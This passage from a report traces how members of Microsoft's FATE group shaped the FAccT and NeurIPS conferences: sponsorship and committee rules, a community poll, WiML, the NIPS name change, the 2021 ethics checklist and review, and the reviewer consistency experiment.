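| No one serves on both committees | No overlap between the lists; in 2023 all six Executive Committee members were on both |
| At most one Executive Committee member from each organization, and one from industry | The membership fits both limits |
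| At most two Steering Committee members from each organization | Microsoft has none; Google and Google DeepMind have four together |
| Steering Committee members disclose their funding and interests | The bylaws require it, but FAccT has not published statements for everyone |
| Members do not vote on sponsors that employ or fund them, or on those sponsors' direct competitors | Not in the sponsorship policy |
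| No sponsor provides more than 20% of sponsorship money | Not in the sponsorship policy |
| Accepting money does not imply endorsement | In the sponsorship policy |
| FAccT publishes its budget online, with each sponsor's contribution | The chairs share budget information at a public meeting and on Slack |

FAccT's *Sponsorship Policy* links to the review but does not attribute any of these changes to it, and some may have happened for other reasons. For instance, an Executive Committee with one company employee fits the proposed limits whether or not FAccT adopted them.

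Disclosure has improved but is still incomplete. In 2023, FAccT required disclosure statements from its Executive Committee but not from its Steering Committee. By August 2026, the Steering Committee page listed 38 members and had 13 statements, at least one of them from someone no longer on the list.

The Executive Committee also reported that its members had received no instructions from their employers or funders about committee decisions (FAccT, 2022). It prepared the document containing this statement in April 2022 and later updated it. In July 2026 the document had an entry for Young, who mentioned an internship at Microsoft Research in 2020, but none for Wortman Vaughan.

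The proposed 20% cap would have made little difference to Microsoft but would have reduced the conference's funding. Each of the four largest sponsors in 2022 gave 20.5% of the total. Reducing their contributions would also have reduced the total, so if the smaller sponsors had given the same amount, each of the four could have given at most $65,000, and FAccT would have lost $40,000. Its highest sponsorship level is still $75,000, which would comply with the cap only if the conference raised at least $375,000.

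The recusal rule would affect Microsoft more. Because it covers direct competitors, it would stop a Microsoft employee from voting on sponsorship by Microsoft, Google or Amazon. Under the current policy, FAccT accepts a sponsor's money unless a majority votes against it, and it holds a vote only if at least two members object. In 2022 every new sponsor went to a vote.

### The 2025 community poll

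At FAccT's 2025 town hall, an attendee who raised concerns about corporate funding received a standing ovation. A poll that summer, reported in *Taking Stock at FAccT* (Dudy, Simson and Long, 2026), found opinion more divided. It used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. Six people at a conference session wrote the first 33 statements, and 128 people voted.

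Voters were split on whether FAccT should refuse sponsorship from big corporations, with 34% in favor, 43% against and the rest passing. A compromise, taking only as much industry money as the conference needs to operate, had 38% in favor and 28% against. A clear majority, 72%, opposed cutting sponsorship by ending financial support for attendees.

At most 50 people voted on a statement that FAccT should examine the prominence of corporate papers and narratives and include more people and topics from outside the United States and Europe, and 72% agreed. The result may overstate support for the critics, because some voters may have agreed mainly with the call to include more people and topics.

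Many participants did not feel able to judge how FAccT works. Half passed on a statement that the technology industry's influence had been noticeable and sometimes problematic, and 57% passed on whether FAccT was good at acting on earlier requests. Forty-five percent favored keeping the organizers unpaid, and 21% opposed it.

The voters were volunteers, equal in number to about 6.5% of the members of FAccT's main Slack channel, and Dudy and colleagues could not tell how well they represented the community. People could also vote more than once from different devices, and older statements received more votes. None of the statements mentioned Microsoft or the make-up of the committees. The poll therefore measured opinion about company money, of which Microsoft gave little, but not about the committee seats held by Microsoft employees.

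## Chairs and workshops at NeurIPS

Members of FATE also held senior positions at NeurIPS. NeurIPS received 6,614 submissions in 2019, according to AIhub's *NeurIPS continues to grow in size and diversity initiatives* (2019), about forty times as many as FAccT that year. NeurIPS chairs can therefore affect many more researchers than FAccT chairs can, but most of those researchers do not study fairness.

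Hanna Wallach held the most senior positions, as program chair in 2018 and general chair in 2019. NeurIPS's *2018 Organizing Committee* lists her co-chairs as Hugo Larochelle (Google Brain), Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi (University of Milan) and Kristen Grauman (University of Texas at Austin and Facebook). Samy Bengio (Google Brain) was general chair that year. In 2019, Larochelle became program chair, and his co-chairs were Alina Beygelzimer (Yahoo! Research), Florence d'Alché-Buc (Télécom ParisTech) and Emily Fox (University of Washington and Apple), according to NeurIPS's *2019 Organizing Committee*.

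Wallach later served on the board of the foundation behind the conference. In 2026 the board reviewed and advised on the choice of organizers before anyone received a formal invitation (NeurIPS, 2026). NeurIPS's *Neural Information Processing Systems Foundation Board 2024* lists Wallach as one of 15 board members. By 2025 she had moved to the larger advisory board, according to NeurIPS's *Neural Information Processing Systems Foundation Board 2025*, and she was still on it in the 2026 edition.

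The table lists the positions FATE members held on the 2018, 2019 and 2021 organizing committees, Kate Crawford's work on the 2021 ethics guidelines, and Wallach's later board service.

| Year | Member | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Hanna Wallach | Program chair |
| 2018 | Jenn Wortman Vaughan | Tutorial co-chair |
| 2018 | Hal Daumé III | Diversity and inclusion co-chair |
| 2019 | Wallach | General chair |
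| 2019 | Wortman Vaughan | Workshop chair |
| 2021 | Wortman Vaughan | Program co-chair |
| 2021 | Kate Crawford | Co-author of the ethics guidelines |
| 2024 | Wallach | Board member |
| 2025–2026 | Wallach | Advisory board member |

Wortman Vaughan and Daumé both worked at Microsoft Research in 2018, but may not yet have belonged to FATE. A biography of Wortman Vaughan on the 2021 conference's website places her in the group, but some biographies on that page are more recent than the conference, so hers may be too. Nicolas Le Roux, a meetup chair in 2019, is not in the table because he was then at Google Brain and joined FATE later.

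### Women in Machine Learning

Wallach and Wortman Vaughan influenced NeurIPS long before they chaired it, through Women in Machine Learning (WiML), the workshop they started with Lisa Wainer when they were students. Accounts differ on whether four or five women shared the hotel room at the 2005 conference. WiML's own history lists four, with Angela Yu as the fourth. Wallach later corrected her estimate of that year's conference attendance from about 600 to about 900.

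Linn reports in *Finding a community*, an article for Microsoft, that 100 people attended the first workshop in 2006, but Polhemus (2015) gives the number as 60 in *Amy Greenwald Delivers Opening Remarks*. The University of Pennsylvania, where Wortman Vaughan was a student and Wallach was a visiting student, paid for much of the workshop. To keep it going, the founders worked with Amy Greenwald of Brown University to obtain a grant from the US National Science Foundation.

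WiML moved from the Grace Hopper conference to NeurIPS in 2008. It usually paid the travel costs of students who presented their work, so after the move they could also attend the main conference. Wallach told Microsoft Research that the timing helped too, because women who had met at the workshop the day before would see familiar faces at the conference for the rest of the week.

The tenth workshop, in 2015, sold out with 265 registrants. For the twentieth, in 2025, WiML received over 400 submissions and accepted 250. It had also become a nonprofit with a mentoring program. Its board, whose first president was Wallach, took over long-term planning from each year's organizers. By 2025 Wallach was no longer very actively involved, and WiML has continued without her, with a symposium at ICML in 2026.

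WiML supports women who do machine learning, whatever their subject, and has affected fairness research indirectly. Wallach said it had influenced her decision to focus on marginalized groups, and that she had met many of her collaborators through it. It also came before several similar groups, such as Black in AI, which Timnit Gebru co-founded while a postdoctoral researcher at Microsoft in New York.

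### The change of name

The board changed the conference's abbreviation from NIPS to NeurIPS during Wallach's year as program chair. In March 2018, professors and students at Johns Hopkins University wrote to the board asking for a new name. They argued that the old one invited sexual puns and could contribute to a "hostile environment", according to the AI news site Synced's *Poll Results Released* (2018). More than 120 academics signed the letter, according to an article on the website Madan.

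The organizers then surveyed 2,270 conference participants. An archived copy of Wikipedia's *Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems* gives the results by gender. Of the 294 women, 44% agreed with a change and 40% disagreed, while 28% of the 1,881 men agreed and 55% disagreed. Because men outnumbered women by more than six to one, the overall result mostly reflected men's views.

In October the board kept the name, saying that the survey had shown no clear consensus and that nobody had come up with a much better name. *NIPS Name Debate*, a critique researchers wrote the following month, argued that the board had misunderstood the problems facing women in science. It also called the survey badly designed and the statistical analysis faulty.

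Nearly 2,000 people signed a petition to change the conference's name, according to Gizmodo's *NIPS AI Conference Changes Name Following Protests*. The board reversed its decision on November 16, about two weeks before the conference. In an email quoted in Synced's *Name Flip-Flop* (2018), the trustees wrote that the new abbreviation had "sprung up organically" in the community. They did not present the change as a response to the protests, although the timing suggests that the protests mattered.

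### Other changes in 2018 and 2019

Daumé and Katherine Heller of Duke University were the diversity and inclusion chairs in 2018. The position may have been new. NeurIPS also introduced a code of conduct that year, supported childcare and held a public meeting about inclusion. NeurIPS's *Diversity & Inclusion* page describes these efforts as building on WiML and other volunteer groups, and credits WiML with introducing a room for mothers.

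Alice Oh, who advised the diversity chairs in 2018, and Charles Isbell, who took over from Daumé in 2019, were both general chairs of FAccT in 2022. Neither was in FATE, so the group was not the only link between NeurIPS and FAccT.

NeurIPS was growing quickly. In 2018 it received 4,854 submissions, accepted 1,010 and had 8,300 registered attendees, according to the IEEE Signal Processing Society's *NeurIPS 2018 Conference Review*. In 2019 submissions rose by about 1,800 and attendance set another record. The conference accepted about 1,400 papers, or 21%. (AIhub gives 15.5%, which does not match its own figures.) Space was limited and some researchers had trouble getting visas, so the organizers streamed every talk and supported local meetups in 35 countries. Over 300 Microsoft researchers were involved in the 2019 program, according to Microsoft Research, so FATE was only a small part of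 the company's presence.

The main change in how NeurIPS handled papers in 2019 concerned reproducibility, meaning whether other researchers can repeat a study and get the same result. The conference adopted a code submission policy, added a reproducibility checklist to the submission process and ran a challenge in which the wider community tried to reproduce results. Wallach had overall responsibility for the conference, but the reproducibility chairs, Joelle Pineau of McGill University and Facebook and Koustuv Sinha of McGill, presumably did most of this work. The program applied to machine learning in general and did nothing specifically for fairness.

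### The 2021 checklist and guidelines

In 2020, the NeurIPS program chairs first asked every author for a section on the broader societal impact of their work, and the conference began sending some papers to ethics reviewers. Wortman Vaughan was a program chair in 2021, together with Beygelzimer, Yann Dauphin and Percy Liang, according to NeurIPS's *Organizers* page for that year.

The four chairs replaced the separate impact section with a checklist. In *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) explained that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research but also more freedom in how they discussed it. The checklist appeared at the end of each submitted paper. Its questions included whether the authors had described the limitations of their work and whether they had included the code and data needed to reproduce their main results. Authors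 could answer yes, no or not applicable, and add a short explanation.

Answering "no" was not a reason for rejection. The chairs planned to tell reviewers to reward authors for being open about limitations and possible harms, because authors might otherwise hide them. They also put the checklist in the paper template so that authors would see it while they could still change their work. Authors now had to discuss negative impacts within the page limit, but the chairs raised that limit from eight pages to nine.

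Fairness was one example of a possible negative impact, along with disinformation, surveillance, privacy, security and the environmental harm from training large models. The checklist therefore prompted thousands of authors outside the field to consider fairness, but did not require them to measure it or fix any problems they found.

It is hard to tell how much of the checklist was Wortman Vaughan's, because the four chairs announced it jointly and consulted dozens of other researchers. She did have relevant experience. The checklist was modelled partly on "datasheets for datasets", a way of documenting the data used in machine learning, and the working group on transparency that she led within Microsoft also covered datasheets.

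Kate Crawford, one of FATE's founders, helped write the ethics guidelines that accompanied the checklist. The board had asked the general chair, Marc'Aurelio Ranzato, to form a committee to write them. Its members included legal scholars, machine learning researchers and specialists in AI ethics, according to Bengio, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2021), in *NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Guidelines*. In the guidelines, the committee asked authors to consider whether their data might contain or worsen bias against people based on characteristics such as gender, race or sexuality. The guidelines also covered consent, personal information, safety and environmental damage. NeurIPS had not previously explained publicly what its ethics reviewers were looking for.

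### Ethics review

Ordinary reviewers could flag a paper for ethics review by checking a box and choosing the kind of expertise it needed. Two ethics reviewers were then supposed to comment on the paper and discuss it with the authors and the other reviewers. They could not reject it but could refer serious cases to the program chairs and the two ethics review chairs, Samy Bengio and Deborah Raji. Rejecting a paper on ethical grounds alone became possible only in 2021, according to *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation* (2022).

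*A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*, by Bengio, Raji and colleagues, reports that reviewers flagged 265 of the 9,122 submissions, or 2.9%. The chairs accepted eight papers on condition that their authors make changes, and all eight eventually appeared. They rejected one paper because its authors could not realistically have made the necessary changes in time.

Of the 105 ethics reviewers, 92 had expertise in discrimination, bias or fairness. Reviewers flagged 34 papers for such concerns, fewer than for inappropriate applications (52), privacy and security (51) or research integrity (47). Only 13 ethics reviewers had legal expertise, although reviewers flagged 28 papers for legal concerns. Fairness researchers may have been easier to recruit because they already had their own conference and community.

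The ethics reviewers often disagreed. Among papers with two ethics reviews, one reviewer found an ethical issue and the other didn't in 26% of cases, and neither found one in about 35%. Ordinary reviewers also missed papers that they should have flagged. Late in the process, the chairs searched for keywords and found some of these papers, including ones on generating faces or voices and ones that used datasets their creators had withdrawn for ethical reasons.

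Ethics review continued after Wortman Vaughan's term. Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022) chaired the next round and reported on it in *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process*. NeurIPS still had chairs for ethics review and for diversity in 2025, but its *Organizing Committee* page for that year includes nobody from FATE's lists. One of the ethics review chairs, Stephanie Hyland, worked elsewhere in Microsoft Research.

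### The two-committee experiment

The 2021 program chairs also tested how much a paper's acceptance depended on who reviewed it. NeurIPS had run a similar experiment in 2014, when it received less than a fifth as many submissions. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues describe in *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment* how they chose 10% of the papers at random and gave each one to two committees. Each committee had its own reviewers, area chair and senior area chair, and did not know about the other. The papers' authors did know, and the chairs asked them to reply to each set of reviews independently. The conference accepted a paper if either committee recommended it, unless someone found a fatal flaw.

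The experiment covered 882 papers, and the committees reached different decisions on 203 of them, or 23%. On average, each committee accepted 22.7% of the papers. If both had chosen at random at that rate, they would have disagreed on 35% of the papers (2 × 0.227 × 0.773). The reviewers therefore did better than chance but were still far from consistent.

The results look worse when only accepted papers are counted. Both committees accepted 99 papers, while 203 were accepted by only one, so about half of the papers one committee accepted were rejected by the other. The proportion was almost the same in 2014, so the conference's growth did not seem to have made decisions more random. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023), a later paper on the experiment, concluded that making the conference more selective would make its decisions more arbitrary.

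Many of the disagreements were about borderline papers. When the chairs later asked area chairs and senior area chairs about them, 48% of the responses were that the paper could have gone either way. Some authors may also have affected the results by putting more effort into their replies to the more favorable committee. In 50 cases, authors replied only to the committee that gave the higher average score.

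Reviewers raised ethics flags on 23 papers in one set of copies and 22 in the other, but only three papers were flagged in both. Whether a paper with a potential fairness problem received an ethics review therefore depended heavily on which reviewers it got, although the published results do not report fairness papers separately.

### Fairness and evaluation in the program

The submission figures cover all subjects, so they do not show whether NeurIPS accepted more fairness papers when FATE members were chairs. Keynotes are more direct, though limited, evidence of the chairs' choices. In *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Keynote Speakers*, program chairs Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues wrote that they wanted speakers to address both the technical foundations of machine learning and its effects on society.

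One of the eight, Mary Gray, spoke about the limits of using mathematical models of bias and fairness to achieve social justice, according to AIhub's *What's coming up at NeurIPS 2021?* (2021). Her subject was close to Benthall's criticism of the first FAT\* conference, but she had a general machine learning audience. Gray worked at Microsoft Research but does not appear on any of FATE's lists. Wortman Vaughan and the three other chairs chose the speakers together.

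Workshops have also influenced FATE's members. The first FAT/ML workshop, a one-day event at NeurIPS in 2014, led Wallach to change careers several years before she had any say over the main conference. She said that after attending it, she planned to spend about a day a week on fairness and related subjects. They took up more and more of her time, and in early 2018 Microsoft asked her to co-chair its internal working group on fairness.

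More recently, Wallach and Wortman Vaughan have turned to evaluating generative AI. Wortman Vaughan prepared a keynote on AI and critical thinking for the 2025 WiML workshop at NeurIPS. She had given opening remarks there several times, but this was to be her first WiML talk about her own research. She was concerned that people might rely on AI systems even when the systems were wrong, lose skills or stop thinking for themselves. She said that researchers can measure short-term overreliance fairly easily, but that measuring how AI affects people's critical thinking over many years is much harder.

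Wallach sees a similar problem in tests of AI systems themselves. Developers claim to measure things like harmful content or the ability to diagnose illness, but these are more abstract than the accuracy of a prediction. She argues that evaluators should adapt the methods social scientists use to measure contested concepts such as democracy. She, Wortman Vaughan and others argued this in a 2025 position paper published at ICML rather than NeurIPS.
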